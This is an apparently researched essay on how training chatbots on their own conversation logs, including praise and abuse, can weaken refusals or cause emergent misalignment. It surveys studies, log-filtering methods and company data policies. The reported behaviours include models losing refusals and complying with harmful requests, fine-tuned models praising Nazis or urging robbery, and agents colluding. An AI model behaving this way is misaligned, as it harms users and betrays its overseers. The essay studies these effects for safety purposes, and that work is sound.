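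It is less clear why praise should weaken refusals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the models changed most in the first few words of their answers, where earlier research suggests safety training also has most of its effect. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't" will probably end as a refusal. They offer a partial explanation: a hint slightly changes the probabilities of the opening words, and repeated training magnifies the change. Yet before this training, showing the models "Excellent" or the remark about owls didn't make them more compliant, and sometimes made them less so. A developer therefore can't assume a comment is safe to train on just because the model responds well when it first reads it.

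The effect also grew with model size. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, became less compliant, while the largest one tested, with 32 billion, became 64 percentage points more compliant. The researchers suspect that larger models respond more strongly to what they read, so they have a larger change to learn from in each round.

### Whether the requests have to be harmful

Most people don't ask a chatbot how to build a bomb. In preliminary tests, training on random harmless requests didn't make the models unsafe. The researchers then searched for harmless requests that would. For each candidate, they estimated whether a training step on it would make harmful answers more likely, and they trained on the ones with the highest estimates. This table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench when the models wrote their answers with "Excellent" in view:

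| Requests used in training | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful and 15 random harmless | 72% | 90% |
| Harmless, with the highest estimated risk | 83% | 70% |
| 20 harmless, with the lowest estimated risk | 28% | 55% |

The requests in the last row were supposed to be the safest available, but training on them still more than doubled Phi-4's compliance. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that random harmless requests have no effect, for which it gives no figures. Perhaps training on the same 20 requests for 200 steps is enough to make this particular model refuse less.

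The third row shows that harmless conversations don't necessarily dilute the effect of harmful ones, which matters for ordinary logs. The one exception came from the other version of the method, where the model wrote before it saw the hint. In that version, Qwen3's compliance fell to 14% with the same 5 harmful and 15 harmless requests.

### Friendly users, and the hostile ones nobody simulated

A company is unlikely to attach the word "Excellent" to every conversation, so the researchers also replaced the fixed phrase with comments from two simulated users. One was an enthusiastic learner and the other valued practical usefulness. Both accepted refusals and never asked the model to break a rule. After the first refusals, for example, the enthusiastic user thanked the model for its clear and firm response.

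Even so, Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64%. It reached 55% in the version where the user commented on a finished answer, which is closer to a conversation log. On StrongREJECT, a second test that scores how harmful the answers are, the enthusiastic user raised the result from about 11% to as much as 41%.

In this design, the users who commented on finished answers had instructions to say only positive things about whatever the model wrote. Once the model began to answer harmful requests, they praised those answers too. The praise for refusals may have started the decline, but it can't have caused all of it. A user who thanked the model for refusing and objected when it complied might have had a different effect.

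None of the simulated users was hostile, so the study can't show whether abuse would be worse than praise. An insult might weaken refusals in the same unexpected way. It might also strengthen them, as the control phrase sometimes did, because a model that has just read an insult may be less likely to help. Repeating the experiment with the same requests and an abusive user would be needed to find out.

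The study does show that a polite log can be unsafe. Filtering out every insult would not have changed this training data, and a filter for dangerous requests would have caught the 20 harmful ones but missed the harmless ones that the search found. In another example, Wang and colleagues trained agents on users' thanks, and the agents became easier to hijack.

The models in this experiment practiced on the same 20 requests with comments that were always positive, whereas a real log contains many different requests and reactions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training on a typical log, and it doesn't show that politeness is dangerous in general. It is still a good reason to test a model's refusals after every few rounds of self-distillation, even if its users seem polite.

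### Drift without any retraining

A model can also drift over repeated rounds without any change to its weights, if each round adds to a record that the model reads before the next one. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents, which are models that act on their own over several steps. They named it for the point at which recent rewards outweigh what a model learned in training.

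In one experiment, a small Qwen3 model solved math problems and could pay to use a coding tool, which was worth it on hard problems but not on easy ones. The researchers had trained one version of the model to use the tool. Over five rounds, they filled each version's record with easy problems, then tested it on hard ones. The trained version's tool use on hard problems fell from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. In the version without that training, tool use fell from 45% to 25% and accuracy from 55% to 50%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 157 problems, so the untrained version's drop in accuracy could be chance, but both declines in tool use are too large for that.

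In another experiment, eight agents decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's money grew by 20%; if too few did, the colluders lost 20% and agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each round, all eight saw the others' choices and the results. Training against collusion initially cut the collusion rate, from 77% to 36% when four colluders were needed. But when only two or four were needed, early successes led other agents to collude, and the rate rose again over the three rounds. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to almost nothing.

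The same bad behavior could spread or die out depending on whether it was rewarded early. A user who praises a chatbot every time it backs down and berates it every time it doesn't creates a similar record of rewards within a long conversation. A new conversation would undo the resulting drift toward backing down, but training on replies from late in the old one could make it permanent.

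## When a few bad replies change a model's whole character

Most of the models described so far learned roughly what their training examples showed. Models trained on insults learned to insult, and Meta's small BlenderBot, trained on stock deflections, learned to deflect. In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad answers about one subject leads it to give harmful answers about others. If training a chatbot on its own bad replies to abuse could cause this, hostile users could change its whole character. The evidence suggests that this would take a larger share of bad replies than most logs contain, and that the harmful behavior may spread less when the bad replies follow insults.

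### From insecure code to general malice

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each followed by an answer with a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. Dubiński and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the original study, report that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The change took only one round of fine-tuning, unlike the loss of refusals under repeated self-distillation. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests didn't change in this way.

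The usual test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and another model grades the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 100 (aligned). Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four models and asked each question 30 times. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
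|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The questions are polite and general, so the drop for GPT-4.1 is a large change in disposition. The Qwen results are harder to interpret because those models also scored worse after training on secure code, and Qwen3 became largely incoherent after training on either kind of code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight open models and thirteen training sets, warns that it can be hard to tell real misalignment from a general loss of ability. The reported rate of misalignment also depends on the judge and the cut-off.

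### Bad advice on almost any subject

The effect also occurs with subjects other than code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, math and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

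Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones, and people are less likely to notice the subtle ones.

The researchers also produced the effect without showing the model any bad answers to copy. They scored each reply from o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and rewarded inaccurate ones. The scores alone made the model broadly misaligned, which suggests that ratings could do the same if bad advice consistently scored well. Safety training gave some protection against this, but made little difference when the model learned by copying bad answers.

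### The "toxic persona"

To find out why training on bad car advice led GPT-4o to suggest bank robbery, Wang and colleagues examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder. This is a program that breaks the activity at one point in the network into many directions, in this case 2.1 million, with only 64 active for each piece of text. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can recognize, such as sarcasm.

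The researchers measured how active each direction was on 44 test questions, before and after training on bad answers, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. Then they changed the model's activity artificially:

$$h' = h + s\,d$$

where h is the original activity, d is one of the directions and s is the strength of the change. If a positive s made the original model misbehave and a negative s made a misaligned model behave better, the direction probably helped cause the misbehavior.

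The direction with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so it was named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Several of the next strongest directions related to sarcasm.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters during its initial training on large amounts of text. A malicious or sarcastic character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice can easily reduce the loss by strengthening that character, along with its other habits.

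In a public collection of chatbot conversations, the toxic persona direction was most active on jailbreaks and on passages that users had flagged as offensive. Hostile logs therefore contain the kind of text that activates it. But the lasting change in these experiments came from training the model to produce bad answers. Activation alone doesn't make the logs dangerous, since a model has to represent a villain to understand a story about one.

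### How many bad examples, and how many good ones to undo them

Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad answers in training sets of 6,000 answers each. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, but in coding it appeared only when 75% of the answers contained insecure code. Every set was the same size, so it is unclear whether the share or the number of bad answers mattered.

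Bad replies to abusive users are unlikely to reach these shares of a model's logs. Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.9% of user messages in their logs contained mistreatment of the assistant, and a model answers only some of those badly. But a model can change without the test detecting it. The toxic persona was already more active when 5% of the answers were bad, although the test still showed no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues also found misaligned answers when 5% of the training data was insecure code, but only when they asked for answers formatted like code.

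The broad change is also easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, misaligned answers fell to 0.1% after 35 updates of four examples each. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors were still above their original level after 180 updates.

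Some of the damage is harder to remove. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful chats, and it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled the code it had trained on earlier. That rate is very low, but it is about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts.

A company that trains on ordinary good conversations after a bad batch may therefore undo most of the change without knowing it happened. Wang and colleagues advise developers to check the data near the end of training most carefully. That advice is hard to apply to a system that updates continuously, because its newest data is always near the end.

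### Mistakes that real people wrote

A model deliberately wrote the bad answers in these experiments. Wang and colleagues also tested human-written text, as they report in an appendix. This text included insecure functions from public software, poor answers to math problems, and a collection of questions and answers that were broken or violated OpenAI's content rules. For comparison, they used good examples from the same kinds of sources.

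GPT-4o began giving misaligned answers, sometimes after only five to ten updates. But good data had almost the same effect as bad data, and the misaligned answers appeared alongside incoherent ones. When the researchers excluded noticeably incoherent versions of the model, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, whatever the dataset. The toxic persona was not very active either.

One of these models, trained on harmless Python functions, gave strange but hardly malicious advice on how to keep a neighbor off someone's lawn. It suggested asking politely, then putting up a sign, and finally urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance.

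The researchers suspect that the model became erratic because people's writing differed too much from its own. They had GPT-4o lightly reword four of the datasets, with edits that were often hard to spot, and both incoherence and misalignment fell.

An internal version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, including advice to commit suicide in response to ordinary personal problems. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written text raised that rate up to threefold, and the model stayed coherent. Most of the bad answers were of the same kinds as before, so the training had amplified an existing flaw rather than created a new character. Wang and colleagues don't know whether other slightly misaligned models would react this way, and they don't rule out that more malicious human text could cause emergent misalignment.

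For a company with a log of hostile conversations, the appendix is more reassuring about training on the users' messages than about training on the chatbot's replies. Because a model wrote the replies, training on them is less likely to make another model incoherent, so a real change in character would be easier to mistake for normal operation. But nobody wrote the replies to be bad, and most of them are probably fine.

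The worrying replies are those a malicious character might give, such as returning an insult, carrying out a harmful demand, or deliberately doing poor work for someone rude. A needless apology is also a bad training example, but it has little to do with malice. Still, it is hard to predict which replies are safe to train on. Tan and colleagues caused emergent misalignment by training on answers that only expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

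### Why an insult might limit the damage

The most encouraging result for anyone training on hostile logs comes from another of Betley and colleagues' comparison groups. They kept the insecure answers exactly as they were but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on this version showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, even though they had learned to produce the same answers.

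Their explanation is that a helpful assistant would also write insecure code if a teacher asked for it, so the code no longer suggests bad intentions.

In inoculation prompting, researchers apply this principle deliberately by asking for the unwanted behavior during training only. Tan and colleagues used this method in their experiment with Spanish and capital letters. They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code. The same instruction also worked when the training data contained the odd tastes or examples of cheating on tasks.

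Another of their experiments is closer to a log, where good and bad replies are mixed. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the researchers added an instruction to speak Spanish, but only to the Spanish half of the training data, the model used French when tested without the instruction. By analogy, a chatbot trained on logs where every snappish reply follows an insult should stay calm with ordinary users.

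### Does an insult really explain a rude reply?

The analogy depends on how strongly the insult makes the model expect the reply. Suppose the model is choosing between one particular reply and everything else, and p is the probability it gives that reply. Let z be the log-odds of the reply, log(p/(1 − p)). The training loss is −log p, and it pushes z upward with a strength of

$$-\frac{dL}{dz} = 1 - p$$

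A reply the model already expects gets almost no push. Here are two invented cases:

| Reply in the log | Probability after a polite message | Probability after an insult | Push after a polite message | Push after an insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groveling apology | 10% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Returned insult | 0.01% | 1% | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The user's insult makes an insulting reply a hundred times more likely, but the push barely changes because the reply is still a surprise. The apology is what the model expected, so training on it changes much less. If this is right, abuse explains away a submissive reply much better than a hostile one. (Real replies consist of many words, and training on either one could still strengthen the link between abuse and that reply.)

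The experimental results are mostly consistent. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training generally prevented more of it afterward, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. For the toxic Reddit replies, the correlation was 0.69, and asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" response worked better than asking for a harassing one. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that resembled an effective instruction but didn't mention errors in the code, and it didn't help. A user's insult might not help either, because it doesn't ask the model for an insult in return.

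However, in the experiment on cheating, Wichers and colleagues found that one prompt worked well as an inoculation even though it hadn't led one of their models, Mixtral, to cheat before training. The prompt contained an example of cheating instead of an instruction. A user's insult is also an example of the behavior in question, so it might help even if the model would rarely have responded with an insult.

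The effect also depends on which model wrote the log. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for obviously incorrect answers. They then put the same instruction in front of the standard test questions. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time when it had written the false answers itself, and 21.6% of the time when Qwen3-32B had written them. A model assigns a higher probability to its own replies, so a log from the current version may be safer to train on than one from an older version or a competitor. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers brought no such benefit.

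### Where this protection breaks down

When a model is trained on bad replies along with text that explains them, similar text can later trigger bad replies. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that was meant for teaching, and found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One model, asked about gender roles in this way, answered that women belong in the kitchen. The rate for GPT-4o was much lower, at 0.3%.

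The trigger doesn't have to closely match the training text. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code as a "malicious, evil assistant", it also gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking or honest.

In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. The trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests using that format. Inoculating the model by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly prevented this. But telling the inoculated model never to adopt unexpected characters often made it take on the Hitler persona again, although the rates differed widely between training runs.

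If insults work similarly, a chatbot that has learned to be nasty after abuse could also be nasty to a polite person who pastes in a cruel message from their boss and asks how to respond. It might even be nasty when asked not to be rude. Both are guesses, but a developer could easily test them.

Harmful demands are a more basic problem. Suppose someone bullies a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, and the company trains the model on the explanation. The model may stay pleasant in other conversations, because the demand explains why it gave that reply. But it has also learned to comply with that demand, which it should refuse.

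Small differences in wording can also affect what a model learns. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which it praised users for correct math solutions, and it started agreeing with wrong solutions too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Developers can test instructions and pick the best one, but they can't choose how angry users phrase their insults.

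### Swearing, crude jokes and junk tweets

Coarse language alone may be enough to change a model's character, even though a chatbot can swear at someone and still give good advice. megasilverfist, in *megasilverfist s shortform*, reports that training on profanity caused emergent misalignment, but of a noticeably different kind from that in other experiments.

The experimenter trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 factual answers, reworded to include swear words without changing the facts. An automated judge scored the model's answers to the usual test questions, and the experimenter then read the 75 that scored worst. Only ten were clearly malicious, and two were merely selfish. Many of the others were gruff or vulgar but harmless. A version trained on the original wording gave no malicious answers, so the swearing seems to have had some effect, but much less than the automated scores suggested.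 A company that used such a judge could mistake swearing for a change in character.

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes a similar result with replies that mentioned poo for no reason. The post raises the possibility that such replies have this effect because they break a social norm, but describes that explanation as very vague. Both experiments are informal, so I would not put much weight on either alone.

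The junk-tweet experiment by Xing and colleagues was larger and also measured whether Llama 3 8B obeyed harmful instructions. The model's risk score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 61.4 without the tweets, 68 after training on long tweets that nobody had liked or shared, and 88.8 after training on short, popular ones.

Length seems to explain most of that gap. When the researchers selected tweets by length alone, the score was 89.8 for short tweets and 61.2 for long ones. When they selected by popularity alone, it was 71.2 for popular tweets and 64.8 for unpopular ones. They also had GPT-4o mini sort tweets by quality, counting sensational claims and clickbait as junk. The score was 84.4 for junk and 83.8 for good tweets, so quality made almost no difference to the model's refusals.

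This damage was harder to repair than the emergent misalignment at OpenAI. Even after the model was trained on 50,000 examples of following instructions, its risk score was still 17.4 points worse than the original's. Together, the two studies show that a developer can't count on a few hundred good examples to fix everything. But they used very different models and training data, so damage from junk text may not generally be harder to repair than damage from bad advice.

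### Characters that become harder to tell apart

The toxic-persona explanation assumes that the model switches to a different character and plays it properly. Costa and Vicente think bad training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, and they call this damage persona-model collapse. They had models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide specializing in Himalayan plants, and rate 30 statements about moral values from 0 to 5. Each character rated each statement ten times.

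GPT-4o originally chose one of the two extremes in 19% of its answers. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code, but also to 48% after training on secure code, so more than half of the increase may have come from fine-tuning in general. The result was clearer on a personality questionnaire, where the share of extreme answers rose from 29.8% to 60.4% with insecure code and fell slightly, to 27.1%, with secure code.

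The characters also became less consistent. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, the same character's ratings of the same statement differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases. This happened in two cases after training on secure code and never in the original model. None of the four model families showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so the models hadn't simply become worse at everything.

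Costa and Vicente have another reason to doubt that a villainous character has simply taken over. Without any role-play, most of the models trained on insecure code rated all the moral values highly, including care and fairness, whereas the original models rated those two low when told to play a toxic character. Costa and Vicente acknowledge that both things could be happening at once. Their evidence from inside the model is weaker, because in Qwen3 the internal patterns for different characters became less varied mainly in the last few layers.

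If hostile logs had this effect, they might make a chatbot's character less stable rather than reliably nasty. A tester who asked each question once could get a pleasant answer and miss the problem, so asking the same question many times would be more informative.

### Whether good examples early in training protect a model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a better start makes a model harder to corrupt. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and about 1% of one model's training text was extra documents about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations. Given written scenarios with two possible actions, that model chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the extra documents.

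Most of this advantage remained after the models were trained to be assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the better-prepared model chose the bad action 9% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 34% of the time. Further training on harmless coding and multiple-choice questions didn't undo the benefit either.

Researchers fine-tuned four models on harmful answers about medicine, finance or extreme sports. All four became emergently misaligned, and no kind of early training consistently protected them better than the others. Good examples early in training can evidently improve a model's disposition without making it resistant to bad examples later.

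But these fine-tuning sets contained only harmful advice. A good start might still help when only a small share of the replies are bad, as in a real log. Researchers could test this by training both models on the same log and gradually increasing the share of bad replies.

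## How conversation logs are filtered before training

The number of bad replies in a training set depends on what the company first removes from its logs. The most detailed published method comes from Meta, and it works better when it considers a user's other messages than when it judges each message alone. The companies behind today's assistants explain how people can keep their chats out of training but disclose almost nothing about how they filter abusive chats.

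### Finding the dishonest users

A classifier can filter a log, but it has to learn from messages labeled by people, some of whom may label dishonestly. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested several remedies. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, each simulated user supplies about ten messages and labels every one as safe or unsafe. Honest users always label correctly, while trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time. In the main tests, half of the users were trolls, so about 40% of the labels were wrong.

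The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labeled ones. They kept the training set small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. Mistakes on safe and unsafe messages count equally, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

The simplest filter works on one message at a time:

1. Split the training messages into several parts.
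2. Train a model on all the parts but one, and have it classify the messages in the part left out.
3. Repeat this for each part, so that every message has a prediction from a model that never trained on it.
4. Remove the messages where the prediction and the user's label disagree, and train the final classifier on the rest.

This can work because the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones, so the models mostly learn to predict correctly. A second filter uses the same predictions but counts the disagreements for each user, and removes everything sent by users who have too many. A third filter removes the worst users entirely, then removes the suspicious messages of everyone else.

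| Filter | All users honest | Half are trolls | Half send only subtle abuse marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Weighted score (explained below) | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing whole users did worse against ordinary trolls than removing single messages, because a troll who lies 80% of the time still supplies some correct labels. Removing both users and messages brought the error closest to the 8% that a perfect filter would allow. Even a perfect filter wouldn't lower the error to 4%, because the classifier would have fewer messages to learn from. The combined filter also at least halved the error for four other kinds of troll, including those who mark everything safe and those who label at random.

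It achieved this by throwing out a lot of good data. Against ordinary trolls, it found 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. Losing good data matters less for a company with millions of conversations than for a researcher with 200 messages, provided that the good examples the company loses resemble the ones it keeps.

### Weighing a message against the user's other messages

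The fourth filter doesn't have to choose between judging a message and judging its sender. It gives each message x the score

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(U(x) \setminus x)$$

and removes messages that score too low. Here f(x) measures how trustworthy the message looks by itself, from 0 to 1. U(x) \ x stands for the user's other messages, and g is the average of f over them. In SafetyMix, f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the user chose. For chat logs, which have no such labels, Ju and colleagues used the probability that the message is safe.

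Suppose a hostile user sends nine abusive messages, each with an f of 0.1, and one mild message with an f of 0.9. A friendly user does the reverse, with nine mild messages and one outburst. (The numbers are invented.) If α is 0.3, the hostile user's mild message scores 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. These are the scores for all four kinds of message:

| Message | α = 1 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
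| Hostile user, abusive message | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Hostile user, mild message | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Friendly user, outburst | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Friendly user, mild message | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

With a cut-off of 0.5 and an α of 0.3, the filter removes everything the hostile user sent and keeps everything from the friendly user, including the outburst. With an α of 0.7, the result depends mostly on the message, so the filter keeps the hostile user's civil messages and removes the friendly user's outburst. With an α of 1, the user has no effect on the result. The paper's text gives an α of 0 for this last case, which contradicts its own formula, so the two values were evidently swapped.

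Ju and colleagues also tried the score on real logs. Paid raters labeled 527 user messages from 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3, and the score identified the bad ones more accurately when it took the user's other messages into account. But in the larger log, raters had judged 31% of user messages poor quality, and fewer than half of those were rude or inappropriate. The rest included nonsense and off-topic remarks, which a safety classifier isn't built to find. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the filtered log. Meta later used a much blunter rule for BlenderBot 3x, discarding the good-rated examples of anyone who had sent something unsafe.

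### Subtle abuse that everyone marks as safe

The last column of the first table is the most worrying for chat logs. It covers what the paper calls gaslight trolls, who sent only abuse that was hard to recognize, for example because it contained no swear words, and marked all of it safe. Perfect removal would have cut the error from 21% to 5%, but every filter in the table increased it, and the other methods the researchers tried didn't help either.

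When the filter removed single messages, it caught only 12% of the trolls' messages, and 71% of what it removed came from honest users. About a tenth of the honest users' messages were unsafe, so the training set held roughly ten unsafe messages with the right label and a hundred with the wrong one. The filter learned from the same data, so it probably treated the honest labels as the mistakes.

Removing whole users reportedly eliminated 63% of the trolls' messages and none of the honest users', yet the error rose to 38%. Cleaner data should have produced a better classifier, and the paper doesn't explain why it didn't.

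Ju and colleagues point out that a real chat log resembles this case. People don't label their own messages as abusive, so a message counts as safe until somebody flags it. A developer can avoid part of the problem by using a classifier already trained on trusted labels from other data, as the researchers did with the BlenderBot logs. The classifier will still miss any kind of abuse that was absent from its training data.

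### Which chats the companies may train on

AI companies write much more about getting users' permission to train on their chats than about how they filter those chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), which compared the privacy policies of six American developers, found that Anthropic had been the only one to ask before training on consumer chats. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* at the time, the company trained on a chat only if the user had opted in, the user had reported the chat, or it had been flagged for safety review.

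Anthropic ended this practice in August 2025. Existing users got a pop-up with the training setting already switched on, and they had to accept or change it by 28 September to keep using Claude, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). The setting applies to new chats and resumed old ones.

The table shows the rules for consumer accounts. Google's rules come from its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in mid-2026. The entries for Meta and the retention periods for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the 2025 comparison.

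| Company | How to keep chats out of training | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Turn off the training setting | 30 days if the setting is off, five years if it is on |
| OpenAI | Turn off the training setting or use Temporary Chat | No fixed limit |
| Google | Turn off "Keep Activity" or use a temporary chat | 72 hours if it is off, 18 months by default if it is on |
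| Meta | No clear way | No fixed limit |

SpacexAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, also trains on chats. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) mentions opt-outs but doesn't describe them. xAI's *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum* gives the company's "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for training on users' content in Europe, where the company doesn't ask for consent.

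All of these settings have exceptions for feedback. If someone who has turned off Keep Activity sends feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats along with it, may use them to improve its models, and keeps what its staff review for up to three years. Anthropic and OpenAI also reserve the right to train on rated chats from people who have opted out. A hostile user who has opted out can therefore still influence training with a thumbs-down.

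Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms of six chatbot services as they stood in November 2025 and found that only Claude's provided for using data after a user opts out. But they left out documents that weren't formally part of the terms, and Google's and OpenAI's exceptions are in such documents, so Anthropic probably differs less from its competitors than this finding suggests.

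### Privacy filters and abuse filters

The filtering that companies describe is mostly meant to protect privacy. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID before using them and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, and Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. As of May 2025, Meta made no such commitment in its policies. Contractors who reviewed its chats told reporters they routinely saw information that could identify people.

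A privacy filter does not remove abuse. If a message contains a phone number and an insult, the filter can remove the number and leave the insult.

Separating chats from user IDs might make abuse harder to filter. Ju and colleagues' best methods require knowing which messages came from the same person, and user IDs are the most obvious way to tell. A company could avoid this problem by filtering before it removes the IDs, or by replacing each ID with a random code that reveals nothing else about the user. Anthropic and Google don't specify whether they do either.

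### What happens to flagged chats

A flagged chat is one that a company's safety systems or staff have marked for review. Even if a user has opted out of training, Anthropic may use their flagged chats to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules. This is a sensible use of abusive chats, since training a classifier requires examples of what it should detect.

Anthropic's consumer terms are less specific. ConductAtlas quotes them as allowing the company to train models on flagged material to better detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance our safety research". That wording doesn't clearly exclude training Claude itself on flagged chats. The blog post *Does Anthropic Train on Your Data?* reports that the company keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven.

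Google says it may use Gemini chats to update "safety classifiers and model filters." It can still use chats for protection, including with the help of human reviewers, when a user turns off Keep Activity.

When Keep Activity is on, reviewers also look at some chats to improve the model. They assess whether Gemini's reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, which Google uses to improve later responses. If the chat is abusive, this is similar to the method of Cheruvu and colleagues, who kept the hostile message and replaced the bad reply. Google doesn't publish how many reviewed chats are abusive, or what its reviewers consider a good answer to an insult.

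OpenAI also uses some difficult chats for testing. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests taken from real use. A company can test a model on hostile messages without training on them, but the overview describes requests for harmful help rather than abuse of the model.

As SafetyMix illustrates, a classifier trained on flagged chats gets its examples of abuse only from cases that a person or an automated system has already recognized. Subtle abuse that nobody flagged stays in the ordinary log, where it counts as safe, and the next classifier may learn to pass it too. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged chats would help, but at the rates Zeng and colleagues estimated, reviewers would have to read over a hundred messages to find one that mistreats the assistant.

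Companies can also exclude abusive users from future logs by banning them. All six services that Pandit and colleagues examined may suspend or ban users who break their rules, and all except Google's explicitly prohibit jailbreaking. The terms don't make clear which violations lead to a ban. A ban stops someone from adding to the logs from that account, but it doesn't in itself remove their existing chats.

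### When Claude ends the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models end abusive conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents this mainly as a precaution in case the models have some form of welfare, which the company considers highly uncertain. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations when it could.

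Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructs it not to end a chat if someone might be about to harm themselves or others. Once Claude ends a chat, the user can't send more messages in it but can start a new one right away.

The announcement doesn't address whether Anthropic treats these chats differently in training. If they go into the training data, the feature could affect it by cutting off the end of some of the worst conversations, where insults tend to be more common. The effect on the logs as a whole must be small, because Anthropic expects Claude to use the feature only in extreme cases.

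The user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, so an ended chat may have several branches, perhaps including one in which the user found a wording that got Claude to comply. A filter that removed the ended branch could leave the one in which Claude complied.

User feedback might matter more. Anthropic encourages people to use the thumbs buttons if Claude ends a chat unexpectedly, so a user cut off for abuse can vote against that decision. If Anthropic counted these votes like any others in training, Claude would learn to tolerate more abuse. A company that wants its model to keep ending abusive chats would do better to have someone other than the user judge whether the ending was justified.

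### What the companies don't disclose

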